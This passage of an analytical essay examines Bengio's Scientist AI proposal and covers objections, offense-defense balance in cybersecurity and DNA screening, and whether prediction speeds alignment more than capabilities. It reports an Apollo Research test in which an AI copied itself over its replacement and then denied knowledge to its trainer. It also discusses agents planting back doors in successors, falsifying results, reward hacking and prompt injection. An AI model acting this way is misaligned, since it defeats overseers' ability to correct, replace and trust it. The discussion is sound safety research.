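LawZero described the chance of a dangerous Predictor as "extremely small" under the stated conditions, while noting that the paper gives no absolute guarantee. That description is fair if the emphasis is on the conditions. Scientist AI is not rewarded for outcomes, which is a good reason to expect it to be safer than an agent trained on rewards, but the theorem does not yet establish how much safer.

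### Objections to the argument

#### Self-fulfilling predictions

A prediction can cause the event it describes. If Scientist AI publicly predicts that a bank will probably fail, customers may withdraw their money and make it fail, but the same bank may survive if the prediction is that it is sound. Either prediction could prove accurate, so accuracy alone is not enough to decide which one to publish.

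Bengio and colleagues treat publishing an answer as an action whose effects the Predictor can estimate. The scaffold searches for a number that would still be correct after people react to it. If publishing "90 per cent" would make the chance of failure 90 per cent, and publishing "2 per cent" would make it 2 per cent, both qualify. It then chooses between them by a written rule that people can inspect, such as preferring the less harmful option. If no number qualifies, it can publish the one that comes closest.

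This keeps the choice out of the Predictor's hidden workings, but someone still has to write the rule, and the rule will influence events. Withholding the answer may not be neutral either, since silence about a bank could be taken by its customers as a warning. The safety theorem assumes that silence is the cautious option, and Bengio and colleagues say that cases where it isn't need separate analysis.

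#### A hidden optimiser

Even if training doesn't reward goals, the network might develop an internal process that searches for ways to achieve some aim of its own. Such a process could give accurate answers during training and misleading ones later.

Bengio and colleagues reply that the theorem applies whatever the source of the errors. A hidden optimiser would still have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way, and Predictors that do this should be rare in every band. Bengio and colleagues also require training to include a meaningful share of questions about harm, so that errors on those questions raise the loss. Because the Predictor keeps no memory between questions, it would be harder for an optimiser to carry out a plan over time.

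The reply depends on C_bad being small, which is what the objection disputes. General-purpose search might make networks more accurate, and training would then favour networks that use it. If those networks were also more likely to be dangerous, training would make dangerous Predictors more common without rewarding any consequence. Bengio and colleagues recognise this kind of accidental link and suggest testing for it by comparing Predictors with similar loss and checking whether anything that training responds to also predicts danger. Until someone does this, the possibility of a hidden optimiser is the most serious gap in the argument, because one could arise even if developers followed every rule.

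#### Knowledge that the model cannot put into words

A network may detect a danger without representing it as a statement that people can ask about. For example, the Predictor might respond internally to a pattern shared by toxic molecules but have no statement that describes it. This is part of the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, which is how to get an AI to report what it has learned.

The design addresses this partly by having the Predictor reason through statements in ordinary language. Bengio also argues that safety doesn't require a full solution. He expects that, with enough data and computing power, the system's confident answers will be trustworthy, even if it sometimes answers "unknown" when it has the relevant knowledge. The guardrail can block an action whenever the Predictor is unsure, so such answers would reduce the system's usefulness but not its safety.

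Future harm is rarely certain, so he replaces the question of whether harm will occur with one that has a definite answer. We may not be able to know whether a drug will injure somebody, but the statement "the evidence puts the probability of injury between 90 and 95 per cent" is either true or false, and the Predictor can learn to judge statements of that kind.

The remaining danger is an answer that is confident and wrong. Bengio and colleagues prove that such answers become rarer with more training, provided the Predictor approaches the posterior on the questions people ask. Such answers may still occur on unusual questions. This matters when the Predictor is used as a guardrail, because an agent trying to get past it would have reason to look for these errors.

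#### A dangerous but honest answer

Another objection is that Scientist AI could run into the same alignment failures as an agent even if it worked as intended. Someone might ask it how to cure cancer, and the plan most likely to succeed might be to build a powerful AI agent to do the research. Anyone who followed that plan would face the danger that Scientist AI was meant to avoid.

People could ask how likely the plan was to end in a loss of control, and an honest Predictor would have no goal that hiding the answer would serve, whereas an agent might. The guardrail could also withhold the plan if it made harm too likely. This makes the problem easier to notice, but people would still have to ask the right question and heed the answer.

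The guardrail also depends on how people define harm. Bengio and colleagues write that a definition that could withstand optimisation would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself. They think an imperfect definition is good enough for their purposes, because it affects only the guardrail and their analysis, not what the Predictor learns. That is reasonable if people propose the plans, but if a program searched thousands of plans for the best one that passed the check, it might well find one whose harm the definition misses.

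### What the paper excludes

The safety theorem covers dangers that arise within a single Predictor. Bengio and colleagues explicitly leave out four others:

- **Human misuse.** Someone could use an honest Predictor to plan an attack, so the theorem does not show that Scientist AI is safe in anyone's hands.
- **Honest mistakes.** The Predictor could be wrong because it lacks data or computing power. A system trained on everything known in 1930 might have called chlorofluorocarbons safe refrigerants, decades before scientists discovered that they damage the ozone layer. The theorem would not count this as a failure, since it judges danger by the available evidence.
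- **Agents built on top.** The theorem does not cover a scaffold that uses the Predictor's answers to choose actions.
- **Several Predictors interacting.** A laboratory might use one Predictor to suggest experiments and another to screen them. If both had learned from the same data, they could share the same blind spots, and the paper leaves open whether two Predictors that are safe separately remain safe together.

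They also exclude deliberate attacks on the system, though they expect the design to offer some resistance. Contextualisation turns doubtful text into communication acts, so Scientist AI would not treat "ignore previous instructions" on a web page as a command, or accept an attacker's false claim as fact. This protection could fail if the attacker influenced much of the data or corrupted the software that separates claims from facts.

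## Does faster science help defenders more than attackers?

The safety theorem does not cover human misuse, but Scientist AI counts as differential technology development only if the science it speeds up protects people more than it endangers them. Michael Nielsen has argued that nobody should assume that it will.

### Nielsen's dual-use argument

Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, writes about artificial superintelligence in general and not about Scientist AI. But most of his argument would apply equally to a system without goals. It has five premises:

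1. **Deep understanding serves good and bad ends alike.** Quantum mechanics led to semiconductors and much of modern medicine, but it also led to nuclear weapons.
2. **Some devastating technologies may be cheap and easy to make.** Nielsen calls such a technology a "recipe for ruin" if it could end humanity or kill most people. Nobody knows of one today.
3. **Superintelligent AI would find these recipes sooner.** It would also reduce the skill and money that people need to use them.
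4. **Safeguards on individual AI systems will not last.** People can remove them, and some armies and companies will build systems without them.
5. **Defences will not keep up automatically.** Many of them depend on institutions, which change more slowly than technology.

Nielsen concludes that the main danger is the power AI confers, whether people or machines use it. Even a truthful system without goals, which would not seize that power itself, could give it to whoever asked the right questions.

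Nielsen supports the first premise with an example from biology in *Which Future?* (2026). Gene therapies use modified viruses to carry genes into patients' cells, so researchers have to learn how to control the immune system's reaction to a virus. He compares this control to a dial, because someone who can turn a dial one way can often turn it the other way too. He admits that this is only a rule of thumb, and that whether understanding does more good than harm overall depends on facts about the universe that nobody yet knows. So the premise implies that understanding brings both benefits and dangers, but not that the dangers are greater.

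The second premise is the most disputed. Nielsen thinks people will very likely discover recipes for ruin, but he acknowledges that other experts have very different intuitions and that existing evidence cannot settle the matter.

The fourth premise applies closely to Scientist AI. Nielsen points out that "understand reality" is a clear target, while people will always disagree about which truths are too dangerous to share. In Scientist AI, the Bayesian posterior gives the Predictor an exact target, but the guardrail relies on a definition of harm that somebody has to write. Anyone who obtained a copy of the Predictor could run it without the guardrail.

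### Replies to the argument

In an online discussion of Nielsen's essay, one reader replied that people have often foreseen the dangers of a technology. Physicists thought of the nuclear chain reaction before anyone discovered fission. Biologists have warned about mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms made from mirror-image molecules. The reader suggested that developers could align an AI to avoid technologies that human institutions can't handle.

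Scientist AI would be well suited to giving such warnings, because researchers could ask how likely a project was to produce something dangerous before starting it. Warnings sometimes work, and Nielsen describes how many of the scientists working towards mirror life publicly gave it up. But experts can miss a danger, as the designers of the American Castle Bravo bomb did in 1954. They expected a yield of 6 megatons and got 15, because they assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would not react. Warnings also don't protect against people who want to do harm.

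Another reader argued that only biotechnology and nanotechnology could plausibly produce a recipe for ruin. If so, governments could restrict research tools only in those fields. This would reduce the problem but not solve it, because a single recipe would be enough to cause ruin.

Another objection was that imperfect defences only buy time, and that lasting safety would require an aligned superintelligence. Differential technology development is mostly a way to buy time, but time can be decisive. Nielsen himself points out in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (2024) that whether something is a recipe for ruin depends partly on which defences already exist. A pathogen that would devastate one population might be harmless to another that was already immune. The exceptions are what he calls dominant recipes for ruin, which are extremely difficult to defend against whatever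 else people have invented. The only protection against them may be to avoid the research that leads to them.

One reader agreed that the danger from a superintelligence doesn't depend on who controls it, but thought that people should coordinate its development if they can control it and may need to pause if they can't. Scientist AI could make loss of control less likely and misuse more likely, so anyone deciding whether to build it has to weigh both.

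As Nielsen argues, faster science is not automatically safer. Whether it helps attackers more than defenders depends on what each side can do with the same knowledge.

### What decides the balance

One factor is cost, though society can live with a cheap form of attack if it is willing to keep paying for an expensive defence. For example, anyone can start a fire for nothing, but Nielsen cites an estimate that the United States spent $273 billion on fire protection in 2014 and still lost $55 billion to fire.

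The answer also depends on how quickly people can put a defence in place. Moderna designed its Covid-19 vaccine within days of the virus's genetic sequence being published in January 2020, but American regulators did not authorise it until December. A system that designed the vaccine instantly would have saved only those few days, unless it also sped up the trials or manufacturing.

The balance also depends on whether a defence must cover every weak point. *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) gives the example of a country that builds a wall along its border. A wall along half the border does little good, because an invader can go around it. Doubling its length to cover the whole border would make it much more than twice as effective.

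Garfinkel and Dafoe used this idea to work out what happens when both sides invest more. In their model of cyberattacks, a computer system has N flaws that nobody has discovered. The attacker finds A of them at random, the defender finds D of them at random, and the defender repairs every flaw it finds. The attacker can then expect to have

A × (N − D) / N

usable flaws. If there are 10 flaws and each side finds one, the attacker can expect 0.9 usable flaws. If each side finds five, the number rises to 2.5. If each side finds all 10, it falls to zero. Greater investment by both sides therefore helps the attacker at first and the defender later.

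They found the same pattern in a model of ground invasions, and they identify four conditions that together are enough to produce it:

- A defender who fully covers a weak point can stop almost any attack there.
- With enough investment, the defender can fully cover every weak point.
- With less investment, some gaps remain that the attacker can exploit.
- The attack as a whole fails if it fails everywhere, but does real damage if it succeeds anywhere.

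Missile defence probably fails the second condition. Suppose each side fires the same number of missiles and each defensive missile has an 80 per cent chance of destroying its target. On average, 2 out of 10 attacking missiles get through, or 20 out of 100. A ship cannot surround itself with a solid wall of missiles because they would get in one another's way, so this kind of arms race keeps favouring the attacker.

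Garfinkel and Dafoe treat better tools for finding flaws as a form of investment, since they let both attackers and defenders find more. The same reasoning is a problem for a plan to speed up science in general, because a modest improvement might help attackers even if a much larger one would eventually help defenders, and nobody knows in advance where the turning point lies.

### Cybersecurity: finding flaws and repairing them

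In 2026, AI sharply increased investment by both attackers and defenders. In April, Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find unknown software flaws and write programs to exploit them without human help. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic*, the company gave access to large technology firms, the bank JPMorganChase and partners in the open-source community so that they could secure important software first. On 22 May, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that the company and its roughly 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Anthropic added that progress now depended less on finding flaws than on how fast people could verify, disclose and repair them.

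The early repair figures were low. *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos Flags 23K Potential Open-Source Security Flaws* (Ticong, 2026) reported that the model had flagged 23,019 possible flaws in open-source projects, an estimated 6,202 of them serious. By then, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos found 10,000 critical vulnerabilities in one month*, reviewers had confirmed 1,726 flaws but developers had repaired only 97, or about 6 per cent. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) found this gap suspicious and criticised Anthropic for withholding the details. The figures come from the project's first weeks, so they show how far repair lagged behind discovery at that stage, not how many flaws would never be repaired.

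A lag matters a great deal in Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, which assumes that the defender immediately repairs every flaw it finds. If the defender repairs only a share r of them, the attacker can expect A × (N − rD) / N usable flaws. The table shows the result for a system with 10 flaws:

| Flaws each side finds | Usable flaws if defenders repair all they find | If they repair half | If they repair a tenth |
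|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 3.75 | 4.75 |
| 8 | 1.6 | 4.8 | 7.36 |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | 9 |

When defenders repair half or fewer of the flaws they find, the attacker's total keeps rising until both sides have found every flaw, so the later stage that favours defenders never arrives. An AI that only finds flaws would then help attackers no matter how good it became, unless defenders could use it first.

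By November, defenders were working much harder on repairs. Hendrix and Faler (2026), in *Bugmageddon?*, reported that more than 100,000 flaws had been publicly disclosed that year, over double the total for 2025. Microsoft had fixed a record 622 flaws in a single monthly update in July, and Bank of America had hired 1,000 contractors to deal with the flaws that Mythos found. After a week of outages at Microsoft, Apple, JPMorgan Chase and two American government agencies, Hendrix and Faler suggested that rushed repairs were breaking software.

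Attackers have become faster as well. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) found that AI was measurably changing how quickly vulnerabilities are discovered and exploited. Software developers often keep a flaw secret until a fix is ready. The computer scientist Anil Madhavapeddy argues that this now offers less protection, according to InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026). AI agents can turn small public clues about a flaw, such as a published fix, into a working attack on anyone who has not installed the fix.

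The model also assumes that nobody adds new flaws, but OpenSSF's *The AI Security Gap Hiding in Software Maintenance* (2026) reports that AI coding tools are increasing the backlog of security work. Defenders could therefore repair most of the old flaws and still fall behind.

Garfinkel and Dafoe identify one effect that does favour defenders. If both sides use similar tools, they will tend to find the same flaws, so a defender who fixes those flaws leaves the attacker fewer to exploit. This makes a head start more valuable, because a defender who uses a tool first can fix many of the flaws an attacker would later find with it.

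Scientist AI could help with repairing flaws, the slow part of this work. It could estimate which flaws attackers are most likely to use, so that developers can repair those first. It could also estimate how likely a proposed repair is to break something else. People or agents would still have to write and test the repairs, then install them on millions of machines. A system that only predicts would probably speed up discovery more than repair, which is the opposite of what defenders need.

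### Biology: designing and detecting

In biology, an attacker who has a design on a computer still needs to turn it into physical material, and defenders can guard that step. Biology otherwise looks worse for defenders, because nobody can update the human immune system like software and there are far too many possible pathogens to deal with one by one. Garfinkel and Dafoe left attacks with pathogens for future work.

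Many laboratories order custom DNA from companies, which use software to check the orders. As *Beyond sequence similarity* explains, the software usually compares each order with a list of known dangerous sequences and flags close matches. It can therefore miss a protein that works like a known toxin but has a different sequence.

In 2023, Eric Horvitz and Bruce Wittmann of Microsoft tested whether AI could exploit this weakness. They used AI design models to rewrite the sequences of known harmful proteins while trying to preserve their structure. They worked only on computers and made none of the proteins. According to AIChE's *AI-Designed Proteins Expose Gaps in Biosecurity* (2025), the full study covered 76,080 sequences based on 72 proteins and involved four developers of screening software. Thousands of the rewritten sequences got past the software.

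The researchers treated the problem like a newly discovered software flaw, telling a small group of trusted experts and keeping the details private while the developers improved their software. Microsoft's *Researchers find — and help fix — a hidden biosecurity threat* describes ten months of work that ended with a fix for DNA companies around the world. Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues report in *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders* that the improved tools detected an average of 97 per cent of the rewritten proteins that scored as most likely to work on computer measures.

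Two later studies suggest that this defence is holding for now. In *Experimental Evaluation of AI-Driven Protein Design Risks Using Safe Biological Proxies*, Ikonomova, Wittmann and colleagues (2025) made rewritten versions of harmless proteins in the laboratory and found that a protein could have the right predicted structure and still not work. They concluded that current design tools could not reliably rewrite a protein to escape detection while keeping its function.

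In *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues (2026) then tested whether the software could detect a dangerous sequence ordered in pieces. They cut 5,505 rewritten harmful sequences and 1,036 harmless ones into about 870,000 fragments. American guidance from 2024 called for screening pieces 200 DNA letters long, falling to 50 by October 2026. Two of the four improved tools performed well even at 50 letters. Of the other two, one missed too many dangerous sequences and the other flagged too many harmless ones, but newer versions did better.

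The success may not last. Wittmann and colleagues warn that the existing software would stop working if AI could design functional proteins that barely resemble natural ones. Screening would then have to predict what a protein does, and no tool that can do this is ready for use. Defenders will probably need AI to build one, as *Synthetic nucleic acids in a post-agent biosecurity Era* argues. A highly accurate Predictor could help, since it is meant to judge statements like "this sequence encodes a toxin". But an attacker could also use it to check their own sequences.

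Better software also doesn't help if companies fail to stop dangerous orders. *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* describes a test in which a fictitious organisation without a laboratory ordered DNA that should have raised an alarm. Of 38 suppliers, 36 shipped it, including 12 of the 13 that belonged to the industry's own screening consortium. Scientific progress alone will not close this gap. Laws might, and Britain, the United States, New Zealand and the European Union have put forward rules or guidance on screening.

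False alarms add to the cost of screening because somebody has to review each one, which gives companies a reason to set their software less strictly. In a test of BLAST, a widely used program for comparing sequences, an average of 34 per cent of results wrongly suggested a similarity to something dangerous, according to *Red-teaming as an imperative for strengthening synthetic nucleic acid screening*.

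AI design tools can also be used directly for protection. *Protein design, generative AI and biological security* describes proteins that capture a pathogen from a sample so that a test can detect it, and others that attach to influenza or the virus that causes Covid-19 and might lead to treatments. Vaccine design is another protective use, and it depends on knowing which parts of a virus the immune system can recognise. That knowledge has harmful uses too, but a finished vaccine or test is of little use as a weapon.

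Models that design whole genomes are harder to restrict to defensive uses. The developers of Evo 2 trained it on about 128,000 genomes but left out all viruses that infect animals, plants and other organisms with complex cells. Nielsen reports that the model is very bad at generating viruses that infect humans, as its developers intended. But they also published the model and its training code, so others could train it further on the missing data. Some would have good reasons to do so, because gene therapy depends on such viruses.

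### Which uses favour defence?

A use of Scientist AI is defensive by nature if its answers would still do more good than harm after an attacker had read them. Other uses are defensive only while the right people have the answers and the wrong people don't. Vitalik Buterin's programme of defensive acceleration sorts technologies in a similar way, but a general predictor has to be judged one use at a time:

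| Use | What an attacker could gain | Defensive by nature? |
|---|---|---|
| Cleaner indoor air and general pathogen detection | Very little | Yes |
| Vaccines and treatments for existing diseases | Some knowledge of how a virus and the immune system interact | Mostly |
| Checking that a software repair works | A clue to the flaw, until users install the repair | Mostly, if installation is quick |
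| Finding software flaws | A means of attack until somebody repairs them | Only with restricted access |
| Predicting whether an unfamiliar protein is harmful | A way to test harmful designs | Only with restricted access |
| Designing viral genomes | The design itself | Only with restricted access |

Clean air comes first because defenders don't have to guess what an attacker will do. Filters that remove airborne particles work against many pathogens, including new ones. Nielsen compares this to fire safety, where society made buildings harder to burn instead of trying to make matches safe.

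Restricted access has given defenders a head start. Anthropic's partners could look for flaws before the public had a comparable tool, and the DNA-screening researchers had ten months to repair their software before they published. Wittmann and colleagues still release their most sensitive data only to people who apply through an international biosecurity organisation. The advantage lasts only until somebody else builds a similar tool or makes the same discovery. The screening developers had improved their software by the time the study came out, but a month into Anthropic's project most of the confirmed flaws had not been fixed.

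Developers could try to steer a general predictor towards defence by leaving dangerous subjects out of its training data. This fits poorly with Scientist AI, which is meant to explain as much of the world as possible. A system good at working out hidden causes might reconstruct some of what was missing, and it would be less accurate on those subjects when defenders needed it. The guardrail could instead withhold particular answers, but an attacker could break a dangerous question into harmless-looking parts, just as a customer could order DNA in pieces to avoid screening.

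Controlling who can ask which questions is more practical. The organisation running the system could answer questions about air filters for anyone, reserve questions about protein function for approved laboratories, and keep records that reveal suspicious patterns across queries. It could also spend most of its computing power on defensive projects. All of this requires the organisation to keep the trained Predictor on its own computers, because the Predictor's knowledge is the same whoever uses it. Publishing the model, as Evo 2's developers did with theirs, would permanently give up that control.

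## Would it speed alignment research more than capabilities research?

People would ask Scientist AI some questions about AI itself. Alignment research aims to make AI systems do what people intend, while capabilities research aims to make them more powerful. Both draw on the same knowledge of how neural networks learn, so a tool that helps with one will probably help with the other. Scientist AI would count as differential technology development here only if it helped alignment research more. It would also have to help enough for alignment research to finish first.

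### What researchers would ask

Bengio and colleagues want researchers to ask Scientist AI whether anyone can build a safe superintelligent agent, and how. They also want researchers to ask it whether the assurance of safety could be firm or only probabilistic, and which experiments would help to decide. They ask, too, whether there is a research path that offers strong assurance before each step.

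The Predictor estimates the probability that a statement is true, so researchers would have to rephrase these questions as statements that are either true or false. For example, they could replace "How do we build a safe agent?" with "An agent trained by this method will try to deceive its operators within a year." They could then compare the probabilities for several methods, read the Explainer's reasons and run experiments where the answer was most uncertain.

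In April 2026, Bengio told the podcast host Robert Wiblin that the Predictor could itself become the basis of an agent. The system would estimate how likely each possible action was to achieve both the user's goal and a safety goal. He believes a modified form of training would give this agent guarantees like the Predictor's. The published safety theorem does not cover such an agent, so researchers would need to check the proposal.

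### Why not ask an agent?

Leading AI companies hope that agents will do much of this research. Bengio fears that an agent with its own goals might put back doors in the successors it helps design, because it is more likely to achieve those goals if its successors share them. The agent could also recommend a training method that preserves those goals.

In *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, Bengio describes an experiment by Apollo Research in which an AI system read in its files that a new version would replace it. The AI ran a command to copy itself in place of the new version, then told the human trainer that it didn't know what had happened. This was a controlled test, and sabotaging a whole research programme without experts noticing would be much harder. But Bengio expects agents to get better at deception, and he told Wiblin that good test results are only limited reassurance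 because models can often tell when people are testing them.

Developers would therefore have to know that an agent was trustworthy before relying on its alignment research, but they need that research to find out which agents are trustworthy. The Predictor is meant to avoid this problem. Its training score does not depend on whether a laboratory uses its answers to build a safe or dangerous successor, so it would have no incentive to give bad advice.

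This holds only if the safety argument for the Predictor is correct, including its unproven claim that training rarely favours dangerous Predictors by accident, and even an honest Predictor can be mistaken.

The trust argument also covers only advice, not the work of writing code and running experiments. If untrusted agents do that work, they could falsify the results that the Predictor learns from. Contextualisation offers some protection, because the dataset would record "the agent reported that the test passed" and leave open whether it did. However, Bengio and colleagues require that nobody selects the data to mislead, and an agent that reported only convenient results would violate that condition. People would have to record the most important experiments independently or repeat them.

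### Mistakes that nobody intends

Agents could get alignment research wrong without sabotaging it. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute consider a programme in which each generation of agents helps to assess the next. The programme's final product is an estimate of the probability that the new agent is not scheming (pursuing a hidden objective). They argue that this estimate could be convincing but badly wrong even if every agent meant well.

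They distinguish crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem, from fuzzy tasks, such as deciding what an experiment implies about a more capable system. Experts can agree on whether someone has done a crisp task correctly. On some fuzzy tasks, human judgement is systematically flawed, and training on human approval there teaches an agent to produce work that looks right to its reviewers. The remaining errors will tend to be the ones that reviewers miss. Agents also make mistakes that people would not think to look for, such as naming a file "scheming_test.py" and so revealing the test's purpose to the model under examination.

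In most sciences, later work exposes such errors. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible ether, until the Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905 led them to abandon the idea. Bowkis and colleagues doubt that alignment researchers can rely on this, because an overly optimistic assessment could lead a company to release a dangerous system before anyone finds the error.

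A Predictor is unusually well suited to this job because it is supposed to provide what the assessment requires, a probability given the evidence, and its developers would not train it to win anyone's approval. It should also be good at combining evidence that is not independent. Suppose an agent is equally likely to be safe or scheming, and it passes five tests, each of which a safe agent is four times as likely to pass as a scheming one. If the tests are independent, the odds that the agent is safe are 4⁵, or 1,024 to 1. If all five share a flaw, so that any agent that passes one passes the rest, the odds are only 4 to 1. Human reviewers can easily overlook a shared flaw, but a good approximation of the Bayesian posterior would allow for that possibility.

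But the Predictor's own mistakes would be correlated too. The same gap in its data could distort every answer it gives about an agent, so asking it five questions would not provide five independent checks. Researchers also have no superintelligent agents already known to be safe or scheming on which to test it. They would have to infer from its record on questions they can check that it is reliable on those they can't. Bowkis and colleagues identify the same problem for agents trained on easier tasks.

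### How much faster alignment would have to go

Suppose alignment needs 10 more years of work at today's pace, and dangerous capabilities are 8 years away. Without help, alignment will be two years late. If a tool speeds up alignment research by a factor a and capabilities research by a factor b, alignment will take 10/a years and dangerous capabilities will arrive in 8/b years. Alignment finishes first only if

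10/a < 8/b, which means a/b > 1.25.

With a = 2 and b = 1.5, the ratio is 1.33, and alignment finishes in 5 years, just before dangerous capabilities arrive at 5.3. With b = 1.7, the ratio is 1.18, and dangerous capabilities arrive first, after 4.7 years, even though the tool still helps alignment more than capabilities. If the tool doubled the speed of both, the two-year gap would shrink to one year, but dangerous capabilities would still arrive first.

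The required ratio would rise if the tool arrived late. If it arrived after four years of research at today's pace, alignment would need 6 more years and dangerous capabilities would be 4 years away, so the ratio would have to exceed 1.5.

Slowing capabilities research could make up the difference. When a = 2 and b = 1.7, a delay of about three and a half months would be enough, compared with two years without the tool. In *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, Kahn (2026) reported that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had called for companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules.

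The model treats the amount of alignment work as fixed, which is optimistic. Bowkis and colleagues expect the work to grow as agents become more capable, because they will have more ways to misbehave and their research will be harder to evaluate. Faster capabilities research could then add to the 10 years of alignment work as well as shorten the 8 years of capabilities research.

### Which tasks prediction speeds up

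Whether a exceeds b depends on how much of each field's work consists of questions that a Predictor can answer.

| Research task | What a Predictor could add | What people or agents would still do |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluating an argument that a design is safe | A probability for each step and for the conclusion | Decide what counts as safe |
| Forecasting an experiment | The likely result, so that researchers can skip uninformative runs | Run the remaining experiments |
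| Checking a proof | Likely gaps, and whether the assumptions fit a real system | Write a formal version that ordinary software can verify |
| Writing code | An estimate of whether the code contains a bug or a back door | Write and repair the code |
| Running experiments | Warnings that a run is likely to fail | Almost everything |

Bowkis and colleagues give a reason to expect alignment to benefit more. Capabilities researchers can usually measure what they want, so they can train a model, test it on a benchmark, adjust the training and try again. Alignment researchers cannot safely release a powerful system to see whether it causes a catastrophe, so they have to study substitutes, such as weaker models and artificial tests, and judge what the results imply. Judgement is therefore a larger part of their work, and it is the part a Predictor could speed up most.

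### The laboratories' rival plan

Agents have the opposite strengths because companies can train them most easily on tasks with checkable results. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that it had reached its goal of building an automated research intern, a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction. The company aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. OpenAI argues that such a system could also do alignment research, but acknowledges that alignment may not keep pace with capabilities.

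The company published new estimates in November, in *The jagged frontier*. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), the share of tasks that agents completed without human intervention rose quickly between March and October:

| Time a person would need | March | October |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

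Agents succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25 per cent of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models. So agents do not necessarily do well on a task just because its result can be checked. These figures do not separate alignment from capabilities, and they cannot be used to determine a or b. But they show that agents already do a substantial part of AI research, and Scientist AI would have to improve on that.

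Agents can do some alignment research too. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) tested agents built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. Each tried to find a training method that would reduce one known fault, such as deception or flattery. The rules barred them from copying the behaviour of a stronger model, so any improvement had to come from the method. The best of their methods beat ideas from 28 human researchers, who averaged 2.5 years' experience in AI safety and had up to eight hours each to develop an idea.

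This is good evidence that agents can raise a, although the people had only one attempt. The researchers deliberately chose faults that public benchmarks can measure. They contrast these with problems such as eliciting a model's latent knowledge, where success is hard to judge and a Predictor would be most useful.

*Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) points to the same weakness. It found that people were still pivotal when agents created new benchmarks, particularly in coming up with ideas. It also found that current research agents were not good enough at locating reward hacks, which are ways of scoring well without doing the intended task.

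### What happens when both sides have both tools

OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to become the main bottlenecks. This has an awkward consequence for Scientist AI, because judgement could become the bottleneck in capabilities research as well. If a tool makes a share s of the work k times faster and leaves the rest unchanged, the whole job speeds up by a factor of

1 / ((1 − s) + s/k).

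Suppose that judgement takes up 60 per cent of alignment research and 30 per cent of capabilities research, and that the rest is execution, such as coding and running experiments. A Predictor makes judgement five times faster, and agents do the same for execution. The Predictor alone would then speed up alignment by 1 / (0.4 + 0.6/5), or 1.92. The table applies these invented numbers to the race:

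| Who has which tool | a | b | a/b | Years until alignment is finished | Years until dangerous capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both fields have the Predictor | 1.92 | 1.32 | 1.46 | 5.2 | 6.1 |
| Both fields have agents | 1.47 | 2.27 | 0.65 | 6.8 | 3.5 |
| Both fields have both tools | 5 | 5 | 1 | 2 | 1.6 |
| Both have agents, but only alignment has the Predictor | 5 | 2.27 | 2.2 | 2 | 3.5 |

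In a world without research agents, the Predictor would let alignment finish first. In a world that already has them, adding the Predictor would help by raising the ratio from 0.65 to 1, but dangerous capabilities would still arrive first. Changing the shares would not alter that result, because if the two tools speed up every task equally, both fields gain equally, and alignment started out behind. With these numbers, alignment would finish first in that world only if its researchers had the Predictor and capabilities researchers did not.

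### When feedback favours safety

Joe Carlsmith (2025), in *AI for AI safety*, describes two competing feedback loops. In one, more capable AI speeds up the development of even more capable AI. In the other, people use AI that is safe enough to get better at making the next systems safe, assessing risks and holding back development when necessary. The safety loop has to outpace the capabilities loop or restrain it. His follow-up, *Can we safely automate alignment research*, warns that disaster is likely if AI does the capabilities work while alignment research still depends on slow, scarce human labor, unless alignment turns out to need little work or people hold capabilities back. Carlsmith works at Anthropic, as he discloses in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, though he writes there in a personal capacity.

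Carlsmith hopes for a "sweet spot" in which AI is capable enough to improve safety radically but has no way to disempower humanity. He is unsure whether it exists or how long it would last, since an agent becomes more dangerous as it becomes more useful. Scientist AI might widen the sweet spot. Carlsmith notes that a system can be unable to disempower humanity because it lacks the prerequisites for agency, and a Predictor could in principle stay that way however much it learned, provided nobody built it into an agent.

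The sweet spot is also when a pause would achieve most. If alignment research is going twice as fast as today, a one-year pause in capabilities research allows two years' worth of alignment work at today's rate. Carlsmith concedes that people may reasonably distrust anyone who promises to race now and slow down later. A partial pause can also shift computing power to other models. In August 2026, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons, and the computing power that Astra-class models used for reinforcement learning fell by 59 per cent in a week. About 85 per cent of the freed computing power went to other models.

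Carlsmith's three main objections to relying on AI for safety research are that the AI might sabotage the work, that it might have dangerous ways to escape control, and that people might be unable to evaluate its results. Scientist AI is a strong answer to the first two if its safety argument holds. It helps less with evaluation, because people would still struggle to verify its answers to the hardest questions.

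He also worries that the abilities needed for safety research will arrive much later than those needed to automate capabilities research, and that companies will invest too little in safety. OpenAI's figures suggest that the automation of AI research is well under way, but nobody has built the Predictor yet. A better design would not by itself lead companies to spend their computing power on alignment.

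### Would capabilities researchers use the same answers?

Many useful answers would help both alignment and capabilities research. An alignment researcher might ask whether a training method makes good behaviour carry over to unfamiliar situations, and a capabilities researcher would want to know whether it does the same for skills. Reinforcement learning from human feedback began largely as alignment research and became a standard way to make chatbots more useful. A commenter on *AI for AI safety* doubted that researchers could easily turn even a good understanding of how AI minds work into safe designs without also producing more capable ones.

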